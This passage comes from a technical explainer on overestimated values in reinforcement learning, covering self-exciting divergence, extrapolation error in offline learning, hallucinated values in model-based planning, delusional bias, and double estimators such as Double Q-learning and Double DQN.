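where $I$ is the identity matrix, which leaves $u$ unchanged. The first term in $A$ measures how far training moves the targets, and the second measures how far it moves the estimates. In the two-state example, $A$ is the single number $0.99 \times 2 - 1 = 0.98$, and $1 + 0.1 \times 0.98$ gives the factor of 1.098 again.

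With many transitions, the *eigenvalues* of $A$ replace this number. An eigenvector is a pattern of gaps that the matrix stretches or shrinks without changing its shape, by a factor called its eigenvalue. A pattern grows with every update if its eigenvalue has a positive real part. Yue and colleagues call the largest eigenvalue the self-excite eigenvalue measure, or SEEM, and predict divergence when it is positive. If the second state in the example is updated as often as the first, the largest eigenvalue falls from 0.98 to 0.54, which is still positive. If it is updated ten times as often, the only nonzero eigenvalue is −3.4, and the gaps shrink.

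Ordinary supervised learning lacks this feedback. Qiao, Yue and colleagues (2026) point out in *AdamO* that fixed labels remove the term $\gamma G(X^*, X)$. The remaining term, $-G(X,X)$, cannot have a positive eigenvalue.

In a neural network the growth can be faster than exponential, because larger weights also make the estimates more sensitive to further changes. For a network with two layers and plain gradient descent, the theory gives gaps that grow as

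$$\frac{1}{1 - C\lambda\alpha t}$$

where $\lambda$ is the largest eigenvalue, $t$ is the number of updates and $C$ is a constant. This expression becomes infinite after a finite number of updates, and its inverse falls in a straight line until then. Yue and colleagues fitted a line to the inverse over steps 450 to 500 of one training run. The fit, $0.87 - 0.00144t$, predicted that the inverse would reach zero at step 605. They continued training, and the network's estimates and weights became invalid numbers at that step.

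Most agents use the Adam optimizer, which rescales each weight's updates by the recent size of its gradients. With Adam, the theory predicts that the estimates grow as a power of time, with an exponent equal to the number of layers. The estimates of three-layer networks did grow roughly as the cube of the number of updates, so doubling the training time multiplied them by about eight. This growth is also unbounded, but it takes much longer to produce invalid numbers, so the Atari study's criterion for unbounded growth could miss it.

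Yue and colleagues also trained at different discount factors, where a higher factor gives more weight to the target term, and compared SEEM with the outcome. The runs with positive SEEM were the ones whose estimates eventually passed a million. Within a run, the estimates stayed stable until SEEM rose to a large positive value.

One explanation for the positive eigenvalues is the way networks extrapolate. In a two-layer network with two inputs, changing the estimate at the point (0.1, 0.2) changed the estimate at the distant point (4, 4) about 4.5 times as much. An action at the edge of its allowed range can be such a distant point, so its estimate may rise faster than those of the recorded actions. The maximum then selects that untried action for the target, and each update that moves the recorded action's estimate toward the target raises the target further.

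The prediction depends on several assumptions:

- The dataset is fixed. New experience would keep changing the kernel, and Yue and colleagues do not extend the analysis to online learning.
- The step size is extremely small, so that sensitivities barely change within one update.
- The action with the highest estimate in each state has stopped changing, and the kernel has settled into a steady direction. Both happened after some time in their experiments, but they have no full explanation for it.
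- Targets come from the current network, without a slowly changing copy.

A positive eigenvalue early in training may therefore disappear when the preferred actions change, and an agent that gathers new experience may correct a value before it explodes. Qiao and colleagues relax the assumption about the optimizer by including Adam's rescaling and its running average of past gradients. They show that the gaps shrink if and only if a larger matrix has a spectral radius (the largest absolute value among its eigenvalues) below 1. Their result still requires settled actions and a frozen kernel. They plot two offline tasks, and the loss stayed bounded in the one that met the spectral radius condition and exploded in the other.

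### When a real reward starts the loop

*Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a related loop that needs a reward. Many networks for tasks with a few discrete actions process the state in shared layers, followed by a separate output for each action. If the states before and after a step look alike, raising the estimate for an action in the earlier state also raises it for the same action in the later one.

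Suppose action $a$ in state $s$ gives a positive reward $r$ and leads to the similar state $s'$. Training raises $Q(s,a)$, and generalization raises $Q(s',a)$ with it. The action $a$ may then have the highest estimate in $s'$, so the target becomes $r + \gamma Q(s',a)$. If the two estimates stay approximately equal, repeated training on this one transition gives

$$Q \leftarrow r + \gamma Q, \qquad \text{which settles at } \frac{r}{1-\gamma}$$

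At a discount factor of 0.99, a reward of 1 produces an estimate of 100, the value of receiving that reward on every step forever. If the reward comes only once and no other reward follows it, the correct value is 1. The other 99 is phantom value, which results from counting the same reward repeatedly.

This loop and the two-state example can both be described by one ratio, $k$, which is the next state's estimate divided by the estimate being trained, $Q$. If the next state gets no updates of its own, the target is $r + \gamma k Q$, and $Q$ settles at $r/(1-\gamma k)$ if $\gamma k$ is below 1. The table uses a discount factor of 0.99 and a small positive starting estimate.

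| Ratio $k$ | Final estimate with one reward of 1 | Final estimate with no reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 1.98 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 9.2 | 0 |
| 1 | 100 | 0 |
| 2 | grows without limit | grows without limit |

The loop that Chen and colleagues describe corresponds to a ratio near 1. It needs a reward to offset discounting, which removes a hundredth of the target each time. Above a ratio of about 1.01, generalization adds more than discounting removes, so the loop no longer needs a reward. Chen and colleagues attribute the persistent upward shift only to transitions with positive rewards. That holds under their assumption that the estimates are approximately equal, but it would not hold for the distant actions that Yue and colleagues studied.

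The reward-triggered loop is also harder to detect. Its limit of $r/(1-\gamma)$ never exceeds the ceiling on possible returns, so it cannot cause soft divergence by itself. If an experimenter sets all rewards to zero and keeps training, the estimate fades to zero, just as a justified value would. Comparing the estimate with real returns would still reveal the excess.

Evidence that the loop occurs in practice is limited. In the Atari game *Alien*, Chen and colleagues counted how often the action with the highest estimate in the next state matched the action just taken. With 18 actions and 32 transitions in each training batch, random choices would match fewer than two times per batch, and the counts stayed well above what they would expect if the two actions were unrelated. But a good player often repeats an action, for example to keep moving along a corridor, so frequent matches do not show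 that the estimates are too high.

Their remedy excludes the action just taken from the next target whenever the reward was positive. This breaks the loop, but it lowers the target in states where repeating the action is the best choice. They combine this rule with several other techniques, including an ensemble of networks and an upper limit on targets based on observed returns. On a benchmark of 26 Atari games with little experience per game, the full agent had a higher median score than the strongest earlier method (1.05 against 0.92, where 1 is human performance) but a lower mean (1.80 against 2.25). We can't tell from these scores how much of the gain came from breaking the loop.

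### Normalizing the critic

Self-excitation requires some estimates to respond too strongly to updates elsewhere, so one remedy is to limit that response inside the network. *Layer normalization* shifts and rescales a layer's activations, separately for each input, to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. This prevents distant inputs from producing very large activations. When Yue and colleagues added it to their two-input network, an update had the most effect at the trained point and less further away.

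Applying a simpler version to the two-state example shows why this helps. The states have features of 1 and 2, and dividing each feature by its own size turns both into 1. Both estimates are then $w$, the target is $0.99w$, and each update shrinks $w$ by a thousandth of its value. A single normalized feature cannot give the two states different values, but a network has many features and can still distinguish states by the proportions between those features.

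Normalizing the features prevents self-excitation through any one transition, but two transitions together can still cause it. Suppose two states have the features (1, 0) and (0, 1), and both lead without reward to a third state with the features (0.71, 0.71). All three feature vectors have length 1. If both weights equal $w$, the first two estimates are $w$ and the third is $1.41w$, so the discounted target for the first two states is $1.40w$. Training only on those two states makes $w$ grow by 4 per cent per round at a step size of 0.1.

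Layer normalization usually works well in experiments with neural networks. Yue and colleagues compared it with other methods on an offline walking task, without a separate target network. Layer normalization kept SEEM low and the value estimates stable. Weight normalization also helped, while dropout and weight decay, two common ways to limit overfitting, made little difference. Batch normalization, which rescales activations using statistics from the whole batch, led to strong oscillations.

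Layer normalization helped most when data were scarce. With 1 per cent of the transitions from nine simulated-robot datasets, it raised the total score of one offline method from about 50 to 300, and of another from 70 to 228. With the full datasets, it changed the scores only slightly. In two online tasks, agents with layer normalization but no averaged target network matched agents with the averaged network, while agents with neither stayed near zero. This suggests that layer normalization works outside the setting covered by the theory.

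Too many updates on the same data can also drive values upward. In *Dissecting Deep RL with High Update Ratios*, Hussing, Voelcker and colleagues (2024) collected 1,000 random transitions in a simulated finger-spinning task, then trained the agent on only those for up to 100,000 updates. The estimates started at a reasonable level and then diverged, even for states and actions in the data. Taking the smaller of two critics' estimates did not prevent this. Keeping the actor close to recorded actions reduced the divergence but did not eliminate it, which fits the view that overestimates of untried actions start the divergence and the optimizer amplifies it.

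Hussing and colleagues then divided the critic's final feature vector by its length, so that only the last layer's weights could set the scale of the values. This removed the divergence in the test, and the agent started to learn as soon as it received new experience. Similar divergence also occurred at unpredictable times in ordinary training with 32 updates per environment step, so it was not just a product of the artificial setup.

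Bu, Peng and colleagues studied why some runs diverge while others that differ only in random seed do not, in *Rank Collapse Is Recoverable, Growing |Q| Is Not* (2026). They used unusually wide critics without normalization and stopped a run if the critic's loss exceeded 100 million or its average estimate exceeded a million in magnitude. With four updates per environment step on a simulated walking robot, 31 of 64 runs exceeded one of these limits within 80,000 steps.

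The growth rate of the estimates between steps 5,000 and 15,000 predicted which runs would stop first. It correctly ordered about 78 per cent of comparable pairs of runs on the walking robot and 98 per cent on a four-legged one. At step 15,000, the estimates in runs that later stopped were typically still more than 100 times below the level at which those runs would stop. Growth slowed over time on a logarithmic scale, as the theory for Adam predicts, so extending the early trend as a straight line on that scale predicted stopping times that were far too early.

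Bu and colleagues then trained 32 pairs of agents, using the same seed for both agents in a pair but layer normalization for only one. Of the runs without normalization, 17 stopped early, compared with none of the normalized runs, but the normalized agents had a lower median return. The failure rate without normalization was high because the experiment was a deliberate stress test. On the same robot, critics of the usual width kept their estimates bounded for at least 40,000 steps, even with 16 updates per step.

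*An Investigation of Batch Normalization in Off-Policy Actor-Critic Algorithms* (2025) found that batch normalization in the critic can either improve learning or make the value estimates much less accurate, depending on the mode the agent uses. *Relative Entropy Pathwise Policy Optimization* (2025) presents an on-policy method that benefits from normalization in most environments but depends on it less than off-policy methods do. We would expect this from the deadly triad, because on-policy data keep correcting the estimates that the targets use.

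*A Recipe for Stable Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) normalizes the training loss instead of the network's activations. It subtracts the batch's average value from both the estimate and the target, then divides both by the batch's spread. This leaves the solution of the Bellman equation unchanged and amounts to taking smaller steps when the values are large. In the paper's experiments, it kept the values' scale stable throughout training. Smaller steps can cure instability caused by overly large steps, but they cannot turn a positive eigenvalue negative, so by the eigenvalue test they would only slow the growth in true self-excitation.

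## Values of actions never tried and states never reached

A value can also stay too high because training never corrects it. When values are stored in a table, the agent uses a state's estimate whenever it trains on a step into that state, but updates the estimate only when it trains on a step out of it. If the data contain steps into a state but none out of it, training copies that state's estimate into earlier states without ever testing it.

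### An entry that never changes

Suppose four states lie in a row, no step gives a reward, and the discount factor is 0.9. The agent has trained many times on the steps between these states but never on a step from the last state, whose estimate is still at its initial value of 10.

| State | Estimate | Target | Correct value |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 7.29 | 0.9 × 8.1 | 0 |
| Second | 8.1 | 0.9 × 9 | 0 |
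| Third | 9 | 0.9 × 10 | 0 |
| Last | 10 | none | 0 |

The first three estimates equal their targets, so the temporal-difference error is zero on all the agent's data and the 7.29 will never change. Discounting would remove it, as in the reward-free loop, if the last state led back to itself and the agent also trained on that transition.

This is consistent with the proof that a discounted table has only one solution, because the proof assumes that the Bellman equation holds in every state, and here it holds in only three of the four.

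*Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration* (Fujimoto, Meger and Precup, 2018) proves that tabular Q-learning on a fixed set of transitions converges to the correct values for a different environment. In that environment, any action missing from the data ends the episode and gives a reward equal to the action's starting estimate. The last state therefore gives a reward of 10 and the correct value of the first state is 7.29, so the arbitrary starting estimate has the same effect as a reward.

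The altered environment also takes its probabilities from the data. If the data contain only one play of the slot machine and that play won, every play in the altered environment wins.

### End states with a value

The most avoidable case is a programming error. When a step ends an episode, the target should be the reward alone. If the code also adds the discounted value estimate of the end state, it uses an entry that no update can correct, because no step starts from an end state.

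In the three-state chain, suppose every estimate starts at 10, including those of the two end states. Moving down from the third state then has a target of $1 + 0.9 \times 10 = 10$, and the estimates for moving down from the second and first states settle at 9 and 8.1. Moving up from the first state ends the episode with no reward, but its target is $0 + 0.9 \times 10 = 9$. A greedy agent in the first state therefore moves up and earns nothing.

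If the table starts at zero, the same error has no effect, so a programmer may not notice it. A neural network won't necessarily keep the end state's value at zero, because its estimate for that state depends on its estimates for similar states. If it gives the end state about the same value as the state before, a single final reward of 1 produces an estimate near 100 at a discount factor of 0.99, by the same arithmetic as in the loop Chen and colleagues describe.

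More experience doesn't help, because every new episode ends with the same wrong target. Removing the bootstrapped term at true endings fixes the error.

Unlike a true ending, a time limit calls for keeping the bootstrapped term in the target. If an experimenter stops a walking robot after 1,000 steps, more reward still lay ahead, and a target without that term would be too low. But the target is then only as good as the value estimate for the state where the robot stopped. If no recorded step continues from that state, its estimate is another entry that never changes.

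### Actions missing from fixed data

In offline learning, the uncorrected estimates are for actions missing from the dataset, such as a drug that no doctor in the hospital's records gave. The critic still estimates that drug's value by extrapolating from the others. An estimate that is too low does little damage because it doesn't affect the maximum, but one that is too high can become the maximum and enter the targets for earlier decisions.

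Fujimoto and colleagues call this *extrapolation error*. They demonstrated it by training two DDPG agents on a simulated hopping robot. The first controlled the robot and learned from the resulting transitions. The second trained on the same transitions at the same time but never controlled the robot. The second agent performed much worse in every trial, and its value estimates diverged while the first agent's stayed stable.

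The two agents used the same algorithm and the same data, so the difference must come from whose choices produced the data. When the first agent overrated an action, it tried the action, and the result lowered the estimate. The second agent could overrate actions that the first never took, and nothing in the data corrected those estimates.

Even with a million transitions from an expert, the agent soon preferred actions that the expert had not taken, and its value estimates diverged.

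In *Stabilizing Off-Policy Q-Learning via Bootstrapping Error Reduction*, Kumar, Tucker and colleagues (2019) trained an actor-critic agent on expert data for a simulated running robot. The agent's returns were negative, but its value estimates were enormous. Adding more expert data did not close the gap, though it should have narrowed it if the cause were ordinary overfitting. The standard method often did well with data from a random policy, which tries every kind of action. This supports the explanation that the missing actions cause the inflated estimates.

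The failure also occurs with small sets of discrete actions. *Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019) trained several methods on a fixed set of Atari data collected by a single policy. The existing methods did worse than both that policy and a DQN agent that gathered its own experience. The methods with the highest scores also had stable value estimates.

An agent can correct extrapolation error if it can try the actions it overrates and learn from the results. More records from the same doctors would not correct the error, because the same drugs would remain untested.

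### Constraints, penalties and their costs

One remedy is to keep the agent from choosing unfamiliar actions. In the tabular version of *batch-constrained* Q-learning, Fujimoto and colleagues take the maximum value over only the actions that the data contain for the next state. If the environment is deterministic and every nonterminal state in the data has a recorded action, this method finds the best policy that the data support, which is at least as good as the policy that produced the data.

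With continuous actions, almost no action occurs twice. The neural version therefore trains a generative network to propose actions similar to the recorded ones, adjusts each proposal slightly, and picks the one with the highest estimated value. In the robot experiments, it was the only method that matched or beat the policy that collected the data on every task, and its value estimates stayed stable.

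The method's drawback is that it tends towards imitation. With one proposal per state and no adjustment, it just copies the data, while with unlimited proposals and adjustments it becomes Q-learning again. Kumar and colleagues found that the method often performed about as well as pure imitation, and poorly on random data.

Their own method, BEAR, restricts which actions the agent may choose but not how often it chooses them. Suppose the doctors in the records picked equally among five drugs. A policy that must resemble theirs would prescribe almost at random, whereas one limited only to the same five drugs can always prescribe the best of them. BEAR learned well from random, mediocre and near-optimal data, though its performance sometimes still declined in long training runs. An agent trained with either method cannot learn that a sixth drug would have been better.

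Kumar and colleagues also give a bound that shows how the trade-off depends on the length of the task. After many rounds of training, the average shortfall from the best policy is at most

$$\frac{\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,C\,\delta \;+\; \frac{\kappa}{1-\gamma}$$

Here $\delta$ is the average gap between estimates and targets under the worst action choices the constraint allows. The factor $C$ measures how far the allowed policies can depart from the data, and $\kappa$ is the largest loss of value the constraint can cause in one step. A looser constraint lowers $\kappa$ but raises $C$.

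Raising the discount factor from 0.9 to 0.99 multiplies the first term by 110 and the second by only 10. As tasks get longer, the possible damage from unfamiliar actions therefore grows much faster than the possible loss from forbidding them. These terms give an upper limit, and the actual shortfall may be far smaller.

The other remedy lowers the estimates of unfamiliar actions and leaves the agent free to choose. Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, add a term to the critic's training loss that pushes down the values of actions the agent's policy favours and pushes up the values of recorded actions. For a table, minimizing this loss gives

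$$Q(s,a) = \text{target} - c\left(\frac{\pi(a \mid s)}{\beta(a \mid s)} - 1\right)$$

where $\pi$ is the agent's policy, $\beta$ is the policy that produced the data, and $c$ sets the strength of the penalty.

Suppose the doctors gave drug A to 90 per cent of patients and drug B to 10 per cent, the agent always chooses B, and $c$ is 0.1. The estimate for B is then 0.9 below its target, and the estimate for A is 0.1 above its target. If the agent chose the drugs in the same proportions as the doctors, both estimates would equal their targets.

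Kumar and colleagues prove that, with a large enough $c$, the average estimate over the agent's own choices is very likely no higher than the true value of its policy. The state's value then contains no phantom value, though the estimate for a single common action, such as A, may still be too high. The $c$ needed for this falls as the dataset grows. The method often earned two to five times the return of earlier methods.

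The penalty depends on how rare an action is in the data, not on how good it is. *Reducing Conservativeness Oriented Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) mixed expert and random data for two simulated robots and found that conservative Q-learning did worse as the share of random data grew. The formula suggests that this happens because random data make the expert's actions rarer, so a policy that prefers them gets a larger penalty.

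### Simulated states

In a method called *Dyna*, an agent learns a model of its environment and uses it to generate extra training steps. If the model is wrong, it may generate a state that the agent can never visit. No real step begins in such a state, so its value estimate depends only on its starting value and on generalization. In *Mitigating Value Hallucination in Dyna-Style Planning via Multistep Predecessor Models*, Aminmansour, Jafferjee and colleagues (2024) propose the *Hallucinated Value Hypothesis*, that updating the values of real states towards the values of simulated ones impedes learning.

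The model can simulate forwards, predicting what follows a state, or backwards, predicting what came before it. The update can use one simulated step or the sum of rewards along a path that grows step by step. Combining these choices gives four methods.

| | One-step updates | Multi-step updates |
|---|---|---|
| **Forwards** | Each state on the path moves towards the simulated state after it | The real starting state moves towards the simulated state at the far end |
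| **Backwards** | Each simulated earlier state moves towards the state after it, which may also be simulated | Each simulated earlier state moves towards the real state where the path began |

Only the multi-step backward method always bootstraps from a real state. The one-step backward method also does if it stops after one step back. On a longer path, it can simulate a step out of the reachable area and then a step back in, which updates a real state's value from an unreachable state's value.

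Aminmansour and colleagues tested the hypothesis in *BorderWorld*, a grid of 42 by 42 squares with a goal in the centre that gives a reward of 1. A border that the agent cannot enter surrounds the reachable squares. A network trained on this world might easily predict that moving west can take the agent into the border, because moving west shifts the agent one square almost everywhere else. For a controlled test, they put this mistake into an otherwise perfect model by hand and set every initial value estimate to 1.

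With a discount factor of 0.9, a square 20 moves from the goal has a correct value of about 0.14. Bootstrapping from a border square whose value is 1 gives 0.9 instead, so the agent prefers to walk into the wall.

Each method ran 30 times for 250,000 steps with its best settings. Both forward methods and the one-step backward method with longer paths improved a little and then stopped improving. After 100,000 steps, their highest estimates included squares next to the border. The multi-step backward method and the single-step version of the backward method did not have these high estimates next to the border, and they collected much more reward.

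Bootstrapping only from visited states works because the agent takes real steps from those states, so experience can correct their estimates. Simulated states still receive values, but updates to real states don't bootstrap from them. Errors can enter through simulated rewards, and a network can generalize a simulated state's value to real states.

BorderWorld shows that the failure can happen, but its model error and high starting values were deliberate. Aminmansour and colleagues therefore also tested the methods on three standard tasks, with models learned from 100,000 samples. The multi-step backward method did best on all three. In two of them, Catcher and Puddleworld, the three methods that bootstrap from simulated states did worse than Q-learning without a model. In the third, balancing a pole, every method except the multi-step forward one beat Q-learning. These results fit the hypothesis,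 but multi-step backward updates also spread reward faster, which could also explain their advantage.

More experience may correct the model but not the value of an unreachable state. An agent that keeps walking into a wall collects evidence that the wall is solid. If the simulated state's value is too low, however, the agent avoids the area and never collects that evidence. When the models continued to train during learning, the multi-step backward method still did better in *Catcher* and *Puddleworld*, though the gap between the methods was smaller in pole balancing.

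### Running out of simulated steps

The same failure can occur even with a perfect model. Sims, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *The Edge-of-Reach Problem in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, studied agents that learn from a fixed dataset and a model trained on it. To limit the model's errors, these agents simulate only short paths that start from recorded states. Some states are so far from the data that the agent can reach them only on the last step. Their estimated values are used in training targets, but the simulation always stops before the agent can try an action there.

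Sims and colleagues replaced the learned model with the true dynamics and changed nothing else. On a scale where 100 is roughly expert performance, a leading method's score fell from 87.7 to 7.2 on one walking dataset and from 112.6 to 6.1 on one hopping dataset. Across all six walking and hopping datasets, its scores fell by 31 to 96 per cent. They held up much better on three datasets for a running robot.

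Earlier methods penalized uncertainty about the model. These penalties also happened to lower the values of states at the edge of reach, but they vanish when the model is perfect. Inflated simulated rewards could not explain the failure, because they stayed below 10, while the value estimates would have required rewards of around 100 million.

In a small two-dimensional task, the agent improved for about 25 rounds of training, then started heading for unobserved states and finally ignored the reward. Inserting the correct values at the edge-of-reach states, which made up 0.4 per cent of the states used in training, solved the problem completely. Where the correct values are unknown, Sims and colleagues take the smallest estimate from a group of critics, which tend to disagree most about these states. With the true dynamics, this method scored 101.2 on the walking dataset where the earlier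 method had scored 7.2.

Simulating longer paths or starting from a wider range of states would help, though a learned model can make more errors over longer paths. Simulating more paths of the same length from the same starting states would not help.

### Choices that no single policy can combine

In the cases so far, estimates go uncorrected because a step is missing from the data. An estimate can also combine real rewards that the agent's function does not allow it to collect together. Tyler Lu, Dale Schuurmans and Craig Boutilier called this *delusional bias* in 2018.

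Suppose an agent passes two junctions and earns a reward of 1 for turning left at the first and another for turning right at the second, without discounting. Its value function has too few weights to prefer different directions at the two junctions, so any greedy policy it can represent earns a total of 1.

If the weights favour right, training gives the corridor between the junctions a value of 1. If the weights later shift to favour left, an update at the first junction adds the reward there to the corridor's stored value and gets 2. Each half of that estimate was correct when the agent learned it, but no policy available to this agent earns both rewards.

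Whether the estimate contains phantom value depends on which policies it is compared with. An agent with a more flexible function could earn 2, so the formula with $Q^*$ gives no phantom value. Compared with the policies this agent can represent, the estimate is too high by 1.

*ConQUR* (2020) repeats the original example, in which the best representable policy earns 0.5 but Q-learning with random exploration settles on one that earns 0.3. Any weights that make a certain action look good in one state also make it look good in another, so learning ends in a compromise. *PC-PG* (2020) constructs another problem in which bootstrapping methods fail for this reason, while a method that directly adjusts the policy finds a good one.

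More experience does not fix delusional bias. In the original example, Q-learning settles on the worse policy even though it keeps exploring. A more flexible function approximator can remove the conflict.

Young and Sutton (2020) show in *Understanding the Pathologies of Approximate Policy Evaluation when Combined with Greedification* that a closely related failure doesn't need bootstrapping. In one example, an agent chooses once between a left path through states B and D and a right path through C and E. The value function must give B and E the same estimate, and likewise C and D. The agent measures full returns without error on the path it takes, then switches to whichever path looks better.

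| State | True value | Estimate after going left | Estimate after going right |
|---|---|---|---|
| B (start of left path) | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| C (start of right path) | 2 | −1 | 2 |
| D (end of left path) | −1 | −1 | 2 |
| E (end of right path) | 3 | 0 | 3 |

After going left, the agent compares 0 with −1 and stays on the left. After going right, it compares 3 with 2 and switches to the left. Either way it gets a return of 0, although 2 was available. B's estimate of 3 is entirely phantom value, which generalization copied from a real reward on the other path. Training equally on both paths would give B an estimate of 1.5 and C an estimate of 0.5, so left would still look better.

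## Double estimators

Q-learning uses the same estimates to select the next action and to value it, so a chance error that gets an action selected also inflates its value. Van Hasselt proposed the *double estimator*, which selects the action with one set of estimates and takes its value from a second set, built from separate experience.

In the earlier example, two actions are both worth 0, and each estimate is equally likely to be 1 or −1. The larger of the two estimates averages 0.5. The selected action's estimate in a second, independent set is equally likely to be 1 or −1, so it averages 0, the correct value.

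### Why the result is never too high on average

Let $A_1, \ldots, A_n$ and $B_1, \ldots, B_n$ be two independent sets of estimates for $n$ actions with true values $\mu_1, \ldots, \mu_n$. Every estimate is correct on average. Let $a^*$ be the action with the largest estimate in set $A$. Van Hasselt's Lemma 1 states that

$$\mathbb{E}\big[B_{a^*}\big] \;\le\; \max_i \mu_i$$

and that the left side is smaller exactly when an inferior action has some chance of being $a^*$.

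To prove it, suppose that set $A$ selects action $j$. The two sets are independent, so this reveals nothing about the error in $B_j$, which still averages $\mu_j$. Averaging over all the possible selections gives

$$\mathbb{E}\big[B_{a^*}\big] = \sum_j P(a^* = j)\,\mu_j$$

The probabilities add up to 1, so the right side is a weighted average of the true values and cannot exceed the largest of them. It equals the largest if all the weight is on actions with that value, and is lower otherwise.

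For example, suppose two actions are worth 1 and 0, and set $A$ picks the wrong one 20 per cent of the time. The double estimator then averages $0.8 \times 1 + 0.2 \times 0 = 0.8$, which is 0.2 too low. If normally distributed errors cause the wrong picks, their standard deviation is about 0.84, and the maximum of one set's estimates averages 1.13, which is 0.13 too high.

The double estimator can therefore be less accurate than the maximum. If two actions differ in value by $\Delta$ and the errors are uniform between −1 and 1, set $A$ picks the wrong action with probability $(2-\Delta)^2/8$. Each wrong choice lowers the estimate by $\Delta$ on average.

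| Gap between the actions | Average overestimate of the maximum | Average underestimate of the double estimator |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.33 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| 1 | 0.04 | 0.13 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 |

The double estimator is more accurate for near ties, where the maximum does worst. For gaps between 0.5 and 2 its error is larger than the maximum's, but it underestimates, so it adds no phantom value on average. An agent with a fixed amount of experience also has to divide it between the two sets, which makes both estimates noisier and wrong choices more likely.

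### Double Q-learning

Van Hasselt's *Double Q-learning* builds this idea into the Q-learning update. The agent keeps two tables, $Q^A$ and $Q^B$, and repeats the following steps:

1. It chooses an action $a$ in state $s$ using both tables. In van Hasselt's experiments, the agent usually took the action with the highest average of the two estimates and sometimes acted at random.
2. It receives the reward $r$ and arrives in state $s'$.
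3. It picks one of the two tables at random to update.
4. If it picked $Q^A$, it finds the action $a^*$ with the highest estimate for $s'$ in $Q^A$, then reads the value of $a^*$ from $Q^B$:

$$Q^A(s,a) \leftarrow Q^A(s,a) + \alpha\big[\,r + \gamma\, Q^B(s',a^*) - Q^A(s,a)\,\big]$$

5. If it picked $Q^B$, it does the same with the roles of the tables reversed.
6. It continues from $s'$.

Suppose the next state has two actions, with estimates of 3 and 1 in $Q^A$ and 0.5 and 1.2 in $Q^B$. The reward is 0 and the discount factor is 0.9. Q-learning with $Q^A$ alone would use a target of $0.9 \times 3 = 2.7$. In Double Q-learning, an update to $Q^A$ selects the first action but uses its $Q^B$ estimate of 0.5, which gives a target of 0.45. An update to $Q^B$ selects the second action and uses its $Q^A$ estimate of 1, which gives a target of 0.9.

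Each step updates one table, so a lucky reward changes only that table. The tables are still not fully independent, because each one's targets include the other's estimates.

Double Q-learning converges to $Q^*$ under nearly the same conditions as Q-learning, except that every entry in both tables needs infinitely many updates. To prove this, van Hasselt writes the target for $Q^A$ as the ordinary Q-learning target plus a correction:

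$$r + \gamma Q^A(s',a^*) \;+\; \gamma\big[\,Q^B(s',a^*) - Q^A(s',a^*)\,\big]$$

The first part pulls the estimates towards $Q^*$, as in Q-learning. The correction depends on the difference between the tables, and the random choice of table makes that difference shrink to zero.

Double Q-learning needs twice the memory of Q-learning. Zhu and Rigotti point out that it also learns more slowly when rewards vary little, because each table gets only half the updates. Weng and colleagues recover the early speed by doubling the step size. Each table alone can then have a larger long-run error than Q-learning's, so they average the two tables.

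### The reward-free world again

In the reward-free world with a discount factor of 0.9, Q-learning's estimates settled at 5.4. Now suppose the agent gets two readings of each next action, with independent errors. It selects the action by the first reading and uses the second as its value. The error in the second reading averages zero whichever action the agent selects, so the update

$$v \leftarrow \gamma(v + 0.6) \qquad \text{becomes} \qquad v \leftarrow \gamma v$$

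The steady value falls from 5.4 to 0. If an agent switches to the double estimator when its estimates are at 5.4, they fall to about 1.9 after ten sweeps and below 0.1 after 38. The estimates don't fall below 0, because no action here is worse than another.

Ren, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *On the Estimation Bias in Double Q-Learning*, give a more general account using *approximate fixed points*, which are sets of state values that a noisy update leaves unchanged on average. They prove that each one gives the optimal values for an altered problem, where each step's reward also includes the estimator's average error. They compare this error to "imaginary rewards". In the reward-free world, Q-learning's maximum adds 0.54 to every target, just as a real reward of 0.54 per step would.

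Ren and colleagues prove that, for a double estimator with independent errors, every approximate fixed point is the true value of some policy, possibly one that chooses at random. Such a fixed point can't exceed the value of the best policy, so it contains no phantom value. In a world without reward, every policy is worth 0, so the only possible fixed point is 0.

### Roulette and the grid

In van Hasselt's roulette test, Double Q-learning approached the correct values much more quickly than Q-learning and did not underestimate them significantly.

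If a single-number bet wins 35 dollars while the agent is training $Q^A$, the bet's estimate in $Q^A$ jumps, and the bet becomes the highest-valued one in that table. But the target takes the bet's value from $Q^B$, which the win did not affect. The bet's estimate in $Q^A$ is still too high, but the excess does not immediately spread to the other 169 bets. Underestimation is also limited, because the bets lose only about 5 cents each. Even betting forever has a value of only about −1.05 dollars at the discount factor of 0.95.

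In the second test, Van Hasselt used the grid of nine squares with random rewards of −12 or 10 and averaged the results over 10,000 runs. Double Q-learning earned clearly more per step than Q-learning, but after 10,000 steps its estimate for the starting square was not much closer than Q-learning's to the correct value of 0.36.

This is possible because a greedy agent's choices depend only on the order of the estimates within a state, and Q-learning's errors can change that order. In preliminary runs on the same grid, a higher discount factor made Q-learning worse and had almost no effect on Double Q-learning. This is consistent with the bias from taking the maximum, which can accumulate by a factor of $1/(1-\gamma)$.

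### A network and its older copy

Van Hasselt and colleagues give a lower bound on the maximum's bias that also applies to neural networks. They consider $m$ equally good actions whose estimation errors add up to zero but are not all zero. If the average squared error is $C$, the largest estimate is too high by at least

$$\sqrt{\frac{C}{m-1}}$$

This holds whatever caused the errors, even if they aren't independent. With two actions, if one estimate is 1 too high and the other is 1 too low, the maximum is 1 too high. Under the same conditions, a double estimator's error can be zero.

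DQN already has two sets of estimates, the network being trained and the target network, which is an older copy. Standard DQN uses the target network both to select the next action and to value it. *Double DQN*, which van Hasselt and colleagues introduced in 2015, selects the action with the current weights $\theta$ and values it with the target network's weights $\theta^-$:

$$r + \gamma\, Q\big(s',\, \arg\max_{a'} Q(s',a';\theta);\, \theta^-\big)$$

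It needs no additional network, and the rest of DQN stays the same.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* compares Double DQN's estimates with real returns, the same comparison that had shown DQN's estimates to be too high in all 49 Atari games. In the games it plots, Double DQN's estimates ended much closer to the average discounted return of its own final policy. Its policies also often earned more. In *Asterix* and *Wizard of Wor*, DQN's estimates rose so far that the paper plots them on a logarithmic scale, and its scores fell as the estimates rose. Double DQN was much more stable in both games.

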